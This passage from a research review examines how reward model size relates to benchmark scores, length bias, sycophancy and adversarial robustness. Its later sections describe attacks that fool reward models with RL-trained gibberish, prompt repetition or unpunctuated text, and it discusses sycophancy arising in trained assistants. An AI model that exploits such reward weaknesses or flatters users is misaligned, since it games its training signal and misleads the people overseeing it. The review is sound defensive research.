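| 7B to 8B | 14 | 88.7 (80.9 to 93.1) | 65.0 (53.4 to 73.9) | 69.8 (64.7 to 72.8) |
| 20B to 34B | 6 | 91.4 (80.8 to 95.0) | 67.0 (45.5 to 76.7) | 68.7 (65.9 to 72.1) |
| 70B | 2 | 94.5 (93.9 to 95.1) | 76.6 (76.5 to 76.7) | 73.8 (72.2 to 75.4) |
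| Points per doubling | 24 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Variation explained by size | 24 | 22% | 26% | 14% |

Larger models score higher on average, but scores overlap a great deal between model sizes. A 2B model built on Gemma 2 scored 59.7 on RewardBench 2, ahead of the 20B InternLM2 model at 56.3 and the 34B Starling model at 45.5. The 8B URM model scored 73.9, beating a 27B model by 1.4 points.

How much of the variation in scores size explains also depends heavily on which models are included. Without Starling, size explains 49% of the variation on RewardBench 2. With all 24 models plus Skywork's seven, size explains 9%, because Skywork's models are small and score well. On the average of all seven benchmarks, Skywork's 0.6B model scores higher than 20 of the 24 earlier models, including several with 20 billion parameters or more.

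### Why leaderboard entries are hard to compare

Leaderboard entries are usually built on different language models. The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct did better on math than the 70B models they trained from Llama. Earlier fine-tuning also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B both come from the same pretrained model, but the reward models built on them performed differently.

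Training data also differs, and its effects vary by domain. In the same experiments, an earlier Skywork dataset helped most with safety and staying on topic, while Tülu's helped more with factuality. Combining the two gave a better average than either alone for every starting model. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data, so the top scores may reflect only a few training recipes.

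A training set can also contain test prompts. RewardBench took many of its prompts from published tests, which makes accidental overlap more likely. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users. Skywork's researchers removed every comparison that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and responses for matches as short as five tokens and used a language model to screen the results. They found no further contamination. Such a search can miss a reworded prompt, and no independent group appears to have audited the dataset.

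Developers can fit their models to a benchmark without training on it, by repeatedly choosing whichever model scores best. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores agreed less closely for outside models than for their own, which they had not selected by benchmark score. They suggest that outside developers may have tuned their models to the original RewardBench. Selection inflates scores even without deliberate tuning. If 20 equally good training runs have scores with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points above the average.

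Saturation on RewardBench hides real differences between models. INF-ORM and the 27B model LDL-Reward score 0.1 points apart on RewardBench but 4.0 points apart on RewardBench 2. Frick and colleagues found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF.

Differences in test procedure can also shift a score as much as a change in model size. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three of Skywork's models on RM-Bench for *CodeScaler* and got scores 1.1 to 2.1 points lower than Skywork had reported. The 8B Qwen3 model had scored only 1.0 point higher than the 4B model on that benchmark.

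### Series from a single developer

Comparing models from one family removes many of these differences. The next table gives RewardBench 2 scores for four series, with the average gain per doubling in model size from the smallest model to the largest.

| Series | Sizes | Scores | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 61.3, 68.3, 75.5, 78.2 | 4.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B, 8B | 64.3, 74.7, 84.1 | 6.6 |
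| InternLM2 | 1.8B, 7B, 20B | 39.0, 53.4, 56.3 | 5.0 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 72.8, 76.1 | 1.1 |

Size helped in every series, but the gains above 7 or 8 billion parameters were small. InternLM2 gained 7.4 points per doubling in size up to 7B and 1.9 after that. Malik and colleagues varied the training settings between runs, so their pair of models gives a less controlled comparison than Skywork's series.

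An older result shows that size does not always help, even within a model family. Lambert and colleagues tested chat models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on RewardBench. DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the trained policy can rank two responses by how much training raised the probability of each. The Tülu 2 models improved with size, scoring 71.7 at 7B, 73.4 at 13B and 76.1 at 70B. The Qwen1.5 chat models scored 68.7 at 7B, 69.8 at 14B and 68.2 at 72B.

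*CodeScaler* provides a second controlled series of reward models, this one for judging code. Zhu and colleagues trained a policy on 24,000 programming problems and ran its solutions against tests. They paired solutions that passed every test with solutions that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 comparisons. They added pairs in which the rejected code solved a different problem, then continued training Skywork's 1.7B, 4B and 8B Qwen3 reward models on all these pairs.

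The resulting models scored 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 on RM-Bench. The smallest beat AceCodeRM-32B, an earlier reward model for code, which scored 76.1. But Skywork's models had scored 76.6, 80.5 and 81.4 in the same tests before this extra training, so most of the size trend was already present. The extra training added 2.2, 2.4 and 2.7 points, which is better evidence that specialized comparisons help at all three sizes than that size has a general effect.

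Comparing models of different sizes from one family can show how much a larger model gains from a particular recipe, because the preference comparisons, filtering and test procedure stay the same. This is hard to determine from a leaderboard, where a higher-ranked model may be better for any of the reasons above. Using the same data also removes much of the distortion from test prompts leaking into the training data, although a larger model might memorize those prompts more easily.

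Even a controlled series doesn't fully isolate the effect of size. Larger starting models have usually had more pretraining compute, and Skywork's 8B Llama model is built on a different Llama release than its 1B and 3B models. Skywork also trained all its final models with the same learning rate. During development, it had used a rate four times higher for the smaller models than for the 8B ones, so the shared rate may have suited some sizes better than others.

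## Whether larger reward models rely less on length and formatting

People often prefer the longer of two answers, so a reward model can get many benchmark pairs right simply by favoring length. In most of the available comparisons, larger reward models depended less on length and formatting, and the improvement was greatest on tests where the wrong answer tends to be longer or more polished. Other shortcuts may not weaken as models grow. Larger language models are often more sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they are wrong, but most of that evidence comes from models that write answers, not from reward models.

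### When a preference for length is a bias

Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so a reward model should favor them as much as people do. If it favors them more, it has a style bias. Wang and colleagues measured this bias in WorldPM, their series of models trained on forum data. They used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

To calculate it, call the two responses in each pair A and B at random. Let n₁₁ be the number of pairs in which people preferred A and A was longer, n₁₀ the number in which they preferred A and B was longer, n₀₁ the number in which they preferred B and A was longer, and n₀₀ the number in which they preferred B and B was longer. Then

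φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)].

The same formula works for a reward model's choices. Here are invented counts for 1,000 pairs.

| | A is longer | B is longer |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred A | 300 | 200 |
| People preferred B | 200 | 300 |
| Model scored A higher | 375 | 125 |
| Model scored B higher | 125 | 375 |

For people, φ is (300 × 300 − 200 × 200) / (500 × 500), or 0.2. For the model, it is (375 × 375 − 125 × 125) / (500 × 500), or 0.5. The model's choices follow length more closely than people's do, by 0.3. Because the letters are random, φ also equals 2s − 1, where s is the share of pairs in which the longer response wins.

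Some excess is compatible with sensible behavior. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, a model with no other information is most accurate when it always chooses the longer response, which gives a φ of 1. Label noise can also create an excess. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 65% of pairs and 80% of labels are correct. The longer response is then labeled as better in only 59% of pairs, for a φ of 0.18, while a perfect reward model would choose it in 65%, for a φ of 0.30. A change in the excess as models grow is therefore better evidence than the excess at any one size.

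### WorldPM's scores and forum votes

Wang and colleagues calculated φ on held-out forum pairs for length and for the number of Markdown markers, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. Forum votes correlated positively with both, and more strongly with length. The models' choices correlated with each feature more strongly than the votes did, but the gap shrank with more training data and with larger models. Accuracy on the same pairs rose as the models' φ fell, so the models must have been using better information rather than guessing more randomly.

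The researchers then separated the pairs by length. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer and 57% on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. Over the rest of training, accuracy stayed about the same on the longer-preferred pairs and rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data on the shorter-preferred pairs.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the early bias. In a set of 100,000 StackExchange pairs used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the longer answer had more votes 59.6% of the time. If that share also held for WorldPM's validation pairs, the early model chose the longer answer in 66% of them, for a φ of 0.32 compared with 0.19 for the votes. The model's φ would fall to 0.19 once its accuracy on the shorter-preferred pairs reached 73%, and at 82% accuracy on both groups it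 would be 0.12.

### Learning the majority pattern first

Wang and colleagues propose that a model first learns the pattern that fits most pairs, then learns other features that account for the exceptions. The Bradley-Terry loss makes this plausible. If a model scores the longer response 2 points higher in every pair, its loss is 0.13 when that response is the preferred one and 2.13 when it is not. The gradient on the score gap is also about seven times as large in the second case. Giving length less weight would lower the loss on the exceptions but raise it on the majority. A feature that identifies the better response in both groups lowers the loss on both, which would explain why accuracy on the exceptions rose without falling elsewhere.

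Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data and found that their reward models kept scoring the two responses in most pairs about equally. The pairs the models ranked correctly with high confidence were mostly ones where the longer response was preferred, and most of their high-confidence mistakes came from ranking the longer response first. This supports the idea that length is easy to learn, but it does not show that a larger model would better learn the pairs where the shorter response was preferred.

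Length can also be a proxy for qualities that a weak model cannot detect. Suppose that how much people like a response equals its quality plus 0.2 times its length, both in standard units, and that quality and length have a correlation of 0.5. A model that can measure only length predicts best by giving it a weight of 0.7, while a model that can also measure quality needs a weight of only 0.2. Better models should therefore rely less on length, but only down to the weight that people themselves give it.

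### Style control

Style control, the correction that Wang and colleagues applied to WorldPM's test results, fits the labels with both the model's score and the style of the responses. For each pair, they calculated

R = αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄.

D is the difference between the two responses' scores. The four Z terms are the differences in token count, lists, headers and bold text, each divided by their combined total and then put on a common scale. The researchers chose the weights α and β that gave the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on the test labels. For the version without control, they set every β to zero and fitted only α.

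For example, suppose one response has 300 tokens and the other has 100, so Z₁ is 200/400, or 0.5, before rescaling. The model scores the longer response 0.2 lower. With α = 1, β₁ = 0.8 and no other style differences, R is −0.2 + 0.4, or 0.2. The predicted probability that the labeler chose the longer response is 55% with style control and 45% without it.

Adding the style terms lowers the fitted loss whenever the model gives style more or less weight than best fits the labels, so a large gap between controlled and uncontrolled loss does not by itself show a bias toward long answers. On Arena votes and GPT-4's judgments, the gap grew with training data and model size, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' declining reliance on style. On some objective and adversarial tests, the gap in performance instead stayed constant or narrowed, as would be expected if the models had started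 out giving style too much weight.

HelpSteer2's annotators also rated responses for verbosity and complexity, both of which correlate strongly with length. WorldPM's loss on these ratings increased with training, which further suggests that its scores came to depend less on length.

### The same comparisons at 7B and 72B

WorldPM's fine-tuning experiments include 7B and 72B models that had no forum training and were fine-tuned on the same three datasets of ordinary comparisons. Wang and colleagues published these models' accuracy with and without style control, and the difference shows how much style control helped at each size. The table averages over the three datasets.

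| Test | 7B | 7B, style-controlled | Gain | 72B | 72B, style-controlled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 70.1 | 81.3 | +11.2 | 81.3 | 86.1 | +4.8 |
| RewardBench difficult chat | 63.3 | 80.1 | +16.7 | 73.1 | 84.5 | +11.5 |
| RM-Bench planted errors | 55.4 | 80.2 | +24.8 | 75.2 | 82.3 | +7.1 |
| Arena votes | 62.8 | 64.2 | +1.4 | 64.0 | 66.0 | +2.0 |
| RMB helpfulness | 75.3 | 77.1 | +1.9 | 76.7 | 78.9 | +2.2 |

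On the three adversarial tests, the 72B models were on average 13.6 points more accurate than the 7B models. Style control reduced that lead to 3.8 points, so nearly three-quarters of it came from the 72B models being misled less by style. Style control helped the 7B model more than the 72B model in all nine combinations of test and training dataset.

This can happen with the planted errors because the flawed answers used in this test averaged 489 tokens and the correct ones 423, according to Liu and colleagues. That puts a model that favors length at a disadvantage. The correction has four style weights and this test has only 129 items, so the controlled scores are probably a little too high at both sizes.

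On the two preference-based tests, the correction helped the 72B models slightly more. This difference appeared in only four of the six combinations, but it is in the same direction as the growing gap that Wang and colleagues saw during forum training.

More data, like a larger model, reduced sensitivity to style. Training on 15 million forum pairs before fine-tuning cut the average gain from style control on the adversarial tests from 17.6 points to 10.6 at 7B and from 7.8 to 6.4 at 72B. On this measure, the forum pairs reduced the 7B model's sensitivity to style by about 40%, while a tenfold increase in size without them reduced it by about 55%.

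Best-of-n shows how the bias affects the responses a user would see. In WorldPM's best-of-256 tests, the chosen responses got shorter on average as training went on, and the 72B model chose shorter responses than the 7B model. The two models' results were hard to tell apart on AlpacaEval, where the judge tended to favor long answers, but the 72B model was ahead after the researchers corrected for length.

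### RM-Bench results by size

RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, directly test whether a reward model relies on length and formatting. A model without this bias should do about as well on them as on easy pairs, while a large drop in accuracy suggests that the model uses length or Markdown as a shortcut, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out. Liu and colleagues' published results include four reward models at two sizes each.

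| Reward model | Size | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 7B | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 | 31.9 |
| Tülu 2.5, mixed data | 13B | 69.7 | 61.6 | 46.2 | 23.5 |
| Tülu 2.5, mixed data | 70B | 72.8 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 22.1 |
| Tülu 2.5, UltraFeedback | 13B | 55.2 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 15.1 |
| Tülu 2.5, UltraFeedback | 70B | 78.3 | 64.8 | 45.4 | 32.9 |
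| SteerLM | 13B | 73.8 | 54.9 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| SteerLM | 70B | 48.3 | 54.9 | 54.3 | −6.0 |

The larger model was more accurate on hard pairs in every comparison, but only InternLM2 clearly fits the idea that size reduces the bias toward elaborate answers. The larger SteerLM model was no better on normal pairs, where style gives no clue to the right answer. It improved on hard pairs, where the right answer is the plainer one, by favoring plainer answers. On chat questions, it got 69% of hard pairs right but only 41% of easy ones. A high score on hard pairs can therefore reflect a bias toward plain answers.

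The 13B UltraFeedback model scored below chance on normal pairs, so its small gap between easy and hard pairs is not a sign of good judgment. The 70B version was more accurate at every difficulty level but gained most on easy pairs, where style and correctness favor the same response.

Even InternLM2 improved unevenly. Its accuracy on hard pairs rose from 22.8% to 37.1% in code, but only from 20.0% to 23.7% in chat. Both chat scores are far worse than guessing, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Tripling the model's size apparently did little to stop it from choosing long, well-formatted answers with factual errors.

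### Length without a change in size

Singhal and colleagues used only 7B Llama models, so their results cannot show the effect of size, but they do show how much a reward model can exaggerate a mild pattern in its labels. The researchers trained reward models on WebGPT comparisons, StackExchange votes and synthetic dialogue comparisons. They then had a policy generate eight responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score within each set of eight.

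They also tried adding pairs in which the preferred response answers the given prompt and the rejected response answers a different one. The last two columns of the table show the effect.

| Training data | Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy with added pairs | Correlation with added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
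| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 62.5% | 0.35 |
| StackExchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 72.6% | 0.37 |
| Synthetic dialogue | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 80% | 0.43 |

The WebGPT labels favored longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. These correlations are calculated from the scores themselves, so they are not directly comparable with φ. The added pairs cut them by a third to a half without reducing accuracy, which suggests that much of the reward models' dependence on length was unnecessary.

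Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often was less successful. It removed the correlation with length for WebGPT and StackExchange, but accuracy fell to 52.6% and 61.9%. On the synthetic dialogue data, the correlation remained at 0.62 even after balancing.

The bias also affected the policy. When Singhal and colleagues trained one with PPO on WebGPT questions, 98% of the increase in reward came from a shift toward longer answers.

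### Smaller models trained without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, did compare sizes. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods. In these methods, the change in a response's log probability during training acts as an implicit reward. The researchers had each trained model write new summaries and fitted

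log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] = γ·|y| + error,

where |y| is the length of the summary. They recorded R², the share of the variation in the implicit reward that length explains.

Length explained much more of the variation for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more when the training settings kept a model close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, relies more on simple features.

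This result agrees with WorldPM, and it comes from a different model family, dataset and training method. It is weaker evidence about scalar reward models because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it inherently depends partly on length. The 1B model also moved further from its starting point than the others under the same settings, which could have contributed to the difference.

### Sycophancy and model size

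Agreement with the user is a subtler shortcut than length, because a model has to work out what the user believes before it can favor agreement. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, a form of sycophancy, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports the same trend for Google's PaLM models on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones. Sycophancy increased by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion.

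These results do not show that larger reward models favor sycophantic responses more. PaLM had no preference training, so preference labels cannot have caused its trend. A larger reward model might inherit a similar tendency from the language model it is built from, or it might identify the user's views more accurately and use them to detect flattery.

The evidence on reward models is about how they affect the policies trained against them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked an assistant during reinforcement learning against a 52B preference model. The assistant's feedback and answers to questions became more sycophantic, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes. The experiment used only one such preference model, so it cannot show whether a smaller one would have led to more or less sycophancy.

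Later work suggests that preference training is often a secondary cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before that stage, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. The models were trained directly on preference comparisons or with methods similar to DPO, so the study does not rule out a larger effect from a separate reward model.

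By contrast, *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found that sycophancy fell steeply with model size when small open vision-language models scored fantasy characters. The correlation between the sycophancy rate and the logarithm of the parameter count was −0.96, and the larger models' scores were better grounded in the images. The reported statistics imply that only six models were tested, and the task is far from ordinary preference judgments. Unlike a question of political opinion, it gave the models an image to check their scores against.

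### Shortcuts that the labels correct or reinforce

Perhaps larger reward models rely less on a shortcut when the training labels contradict it and more when the labels favor it. In the example with quality and length, a better model reduces its weight on length from 0.7 to 0.2 because the higher weight causes errors. Reducing it further would not help, since 0.2 matches how much people like length. If annotators also like to hear that they are right, a more capable reward model should learn that preference more accurately too.

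WorldPM's forum results fit this explanation well. The models trained on many examples in which the shorter answer had more votes, and their excess dependence on length shrank. The style-control results also fit if we separate the training labels from the test labels. A model that loses an unjustified preference for length does better on tests where long answers are wrong, but it can do worse on tests where voters favor long answers.

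Two results are harder to explain in this way. Balancing the synthetic dialogue data removed the labels' preference for length, but the reward model still preferred longer responses. Length may have correlated with some other feature that the labels favored. InternLM2's chat scores are also hard to explain unless its training data contained few long, polished answers that lost because of a factual error, in which case training would rarely have penalized the model for relying on length and polish.

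Sycophancy may sometimes be an example of this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with DPO on random subsets of a preference dataset. Sycophancy increased with the number of comparisons and roughly tracked how well the model learned the preferences. Matching the sycophancy of the model trained on the full dataset took at least 75,000 comparisons, and discarding more than 70% of the dataset did not change the level of sycophancy. The paper concludes that the signal is spread thinly through the data, so simple filtering is unlikely to remove it.

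If the comparisons neither favor nor penalize agreement, adding more of them would do little to reduce sycophancy, and a larger reward model might not help much either. Comparisons in which an accurate answer beats an agreeable one would address the problem more directly, much as comparisons in which the shorter answer had more votes could train WorldPM to rely less on length.

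## Adversarial inputs and reward model size

Some reward model weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers, show up on ordinary responses, while others appear only when someone looks for responses that trigger them. Larger reward models tend to do better on fixed sets of misleading responses. Few studies have directly tested whether size alone protects them from an attacker who searches for their weaknesses, and there is little evidence that it does.

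### Three tests of robustness

Researchers use the word "robustness" for results on three different tests:

- In a fixed test, every reward model scores the same misleading responses. The adversarial test sets on which WorldPM's loss kept falling are of this kind.
- In an adaptive attack, someone searches for responses that fool one particular reward model, usually by trying many candidates and building on those that score well.
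- In policy optimization, a developer trains a policy to earn high scores. Nobody intends to fool the reward model, but the training reinforces any response that does.

A reward model can improve on a fixed test yet remain just as easy to attack. Suppose a small reward model overrates 10% of misleading responses and a large one overrates 1%, so accuracy on a fixed test rises from 90% to 99%. An attacker who tries n independent misleading responses finds at least one that works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share the model overrates.

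| Tries | Small model (p = 10%) | Large model (p = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The large model looks much safer than the small one against an attacker with 50 tries, but an attacker with 1,000 tries defeats both almost every time. Holding the second attacker to a 1% success rate would require p, the chance that a single try succeeds, to be about 0.001%. A fixed test with 1,000 items could hardly distinguish this from a p of 0.1%, at which the attacker would succeed 63% of the time. Real attackers also need fewer tries, because they can use the scores to choose which candidates to improve.

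Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found a gap of this kind in Skywork-Reward-V2's 8B Llama model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, and none outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The researchers then trained an attack model with reinforcement learning, using only the reward model's scores as feedback. One version of the attack produced gibberish that averaged 33.6 and outscored GPT-5's answers in 97.6% of cases. Another version averaged 43.8 and outscored them in 100% of cases.

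This reward model would therefore have scored perfectly on a fixed test of random gibberish. The attack proves that the weakness exists, but it had no KL penalty to keep it close to ordinary text, so a normally trained policy might not find the same weakness.

### A fixed test at several sizes

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a fixed test of 1,203 response pairs. About two-thirds concern law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers drafted or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the length about the same. The remaining pairs come from RewardBench's difficult chat questions.

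Eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters ranked between 67.5% and 84.1% of the test pairs correctly. The researchers conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem, because the 20B InternLM2 model did worse than a 3B and an 8B model from Skywork. But those models also differ in their training. The two InternLM2 models are more comparable, and accuracy rose from 70.0% at 1.8B to 79.9% at 20B. Accuracy also rose between two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, from 67.5% at 0.6B to 82.8% at 3B, but the smaller started from Qwen3 and the larger from Llama 3.2.

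The improvement between the InternLM2 models was uneven. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 82.9% on pairs in which the worse answer flattered the user or left out caveats. It fell from 89.9% to 83.8% on pairs with fake or unsupported authority, although a drop of that size on 198 pairs could be due to chance.

### Searched-for failures in 27B to 340B models

Some of the largest reward models have also failed under attack. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. They counted an attack as successful if the target model scored the policy's response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

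| Target | Size | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from Gemma 2 | 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nemotron, from Llama 3.1 | 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Training a policy against the same reward models for too long produced failures only 18% to 24% of the time, according to the human judgments, so a deliberate search was much better at exposing weaknesses.

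The human judges found that attacks succeeded less often against larger reward models, but both model judges found more successes against the 340B model than against the 70B one. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of size, because the three models come from different families and had different training data, and the second reward model varied between attacks. The difference between the human figures for the 70B and 340B models is within their standard errors of five to six points. Llama 405B's low figure for the 70B model may mean that the attacks fooled the judge too, a possibility the researchers raise about model judges in general.

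Each reward model had its own weakness. The 27B model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly to the 27B model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. A fixed test built from one model's failures may therefore be a poor measure of another model's robustness.

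Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the failures to the training data for an 8B reward model as rejected responses, each paired with an ordinary preferred response. They trained a new reward model from scratch and searched for failures again. After two rounds, the search no longer worked. RewardBench accuracy rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, and policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps.

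Retraining the reward model on more than about 1,000 failures made the resulting policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the failures were too similar to one another, so the reward model overfitted to them. They did not repeat the retraining at other model sizes. A reward model that resists this search may still be vulnerable to a different one.

### The same comparisons at 1B, 3B and 8B

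The most direct evidence on model size comes from Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They attacked three Llama-based reward models from Skywork-Reward-V2, all trained on the same 26 million comparisons. For 100 RewardBench 2 prompts that the models had judged correctly, they edited each of the three rejected responses to try to make it outscore the correct one. Each search could test 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps.

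The last column of the table is from a different test and shows how often the score rose when unrelated sentences were inserted into good responses. The numbers in parentheses are the average number of edits, with failed searches counted as 512.

| Size | Spelling and word-order edits | Edits guided by the model's gradients | Edits guided by a language model | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
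| 1B | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.5% |
| 3B | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.6% |
| 8B | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.0% |

Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose steadily with size across these three models, but robustness did not. The 3B model was the hardest to fool with edits. The 8B model was about as easy to fool as the 1B model and was the worst of the three at penalizing unrelated sentences.

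The 3B and 8B models differ by about 27 points on spelling and word-order edits, which is too large a gap to be sampling noise. Something other than size could still explain it, because there is only one model at each size and the 8B model starts from a different Llama release. Training several reward models per size from different random seeds would show how much robustness varies by chance.

Attack success rates may also overstate the danger, because a search that swaps words can turn a wrong answer into a right one that deserves its higher score. This is most likely with edits guided by a language model, which produce the most readable text.

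### Language-model classifiers over a wider range of sizes

Trends are easier to see in classifiers, because researchers have tested them at many more sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples after replacing its last layer with a classification head.

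The six classification tasks were detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, checking whether two passwords match, finding the longer of two words, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, and choosing the more harmless of two conversations. The last two use Anthropic's preference data. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of the input, and an attack succeeded if the classifier misclassified an example it had previously classified correctly.

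These classifiers resemble scalar reward models, since both are pretrained language models with a new output layer. But the classifiers read both conversations at once and choose one, whereas a scalar reward model scores each response separately. The added tokens also came after both conversations, while someone attacking a reward model changes a response itself.

Increasing model size alone improved robustness on some tasks but not others. A ten-step gradient-guided attack succeeded on almost 100% of film reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack's success rate, and on word length, size made no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size gave some protection on film reviews and harmlessness, none on spam, and no obvious protection on helpfulness.

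Howe and colleagues set the number of search steps for each task so that attack success rates would not cluster at 0% or 100%. They used only two steps for both preference tasks. One likely reason so few were needed is that preference labels are noisy, which keeps a well-calibrated classifier from becoming confident. No model reached 75% accuracy on either task. Reversing a prediction made with 55% confidence takes a shift of 0.2 in the log odds, while reversing one made with 99% confidence takes 4.6. Reward models that predict small score gaps may be easy to attack for the same reason.

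The researchers then trained the classifiers on successful attacks, adding 200 new attacked examples in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round took more. Larger models kept any initial advantage, but adversarial training did not widen it.

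Model size mattered more when the test attack differed from the one used in training. After training against strings at the end of the input, larger Pythia models also resisted most attacks that placed the string 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Small models benefited more than large ones, however, when they were trained on random strings and tested with the gradient-guided search.

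This suggests that a larger reward model might learn more from each failure that developers add to its training data. Nobody seems to have tested this by adversarially training reward models of several sizes and attacking each one.

### Larger models as judges

Studies of language models that give their judgments as text also find that larger models are not reliably more robust. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added seven kinds of persuasive wording to answers from six benchmarks and tested 14 judges. A 1B Llama model was especially vulnerable, but vulnerability did not fall consistently as size increased. When the persuasive wording did affect scores, it changed GPT-4o's more than those of the smaller GPT-4o mini.

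The choice of model and its training also matter. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes differences between judges to model family and alignment training as well as scale. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that robustness depended heavily on the judge model and on the wording of its instructions, though scalar reward models have no such instructions.

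*Reward Under Attack* (2026) gives a similar warning about process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A search found tokens that raised a 7B Qwen model's scores on eight math problems, but the same tokens did not raise its scores on eight new ones. This happened even though the search had found larger high-scoring regions for this model than for a 1.5B Skywork model. The test is small, but it shows that a weakness found on a few prompts may not extend to others.

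### More ordinary comparisons or targeted ones

WorldPM attributes mistakes on polished but flawed responses to a shortage of training data. If this is right, and also applies to failures found by deliberate search, developers could address both by collecting more ordinary comparisons. Results from Tamber and colleagues give this some support. They trained 3B reward models from the same Llama model that Skywork used, on HelpSteer3 and an earlier Skywork dataset of 80,000 comparisons. One version combined four kinds of adversarial training.

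| 3B reward model | Spelling and word-order edits | Gradient-guided edits | Language-model-guided edits | Unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dataset | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Small dataset, adversarial training | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |
| Skywork, 26 million comparisons | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |

Training on the 26 million comparisons made reward models about as robust to edits as adversarial training on the small dataset did. This evidence is rough because Skywork's data was also more heavily curated and the training settings differed, but it suggests that training on ordinary comparisons can make reward models harder to attack.

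However, more than half of the attacks still succeeded against the 3B model, and the 8B model trained on the same 26 million comparisons was much more vulnerable. This is probably because ordinary comparisons contain few responses like the ones an attacker finds. If no training pair includes gibberish, the Bradley-Terry loss does not directly penalize a high score for it.

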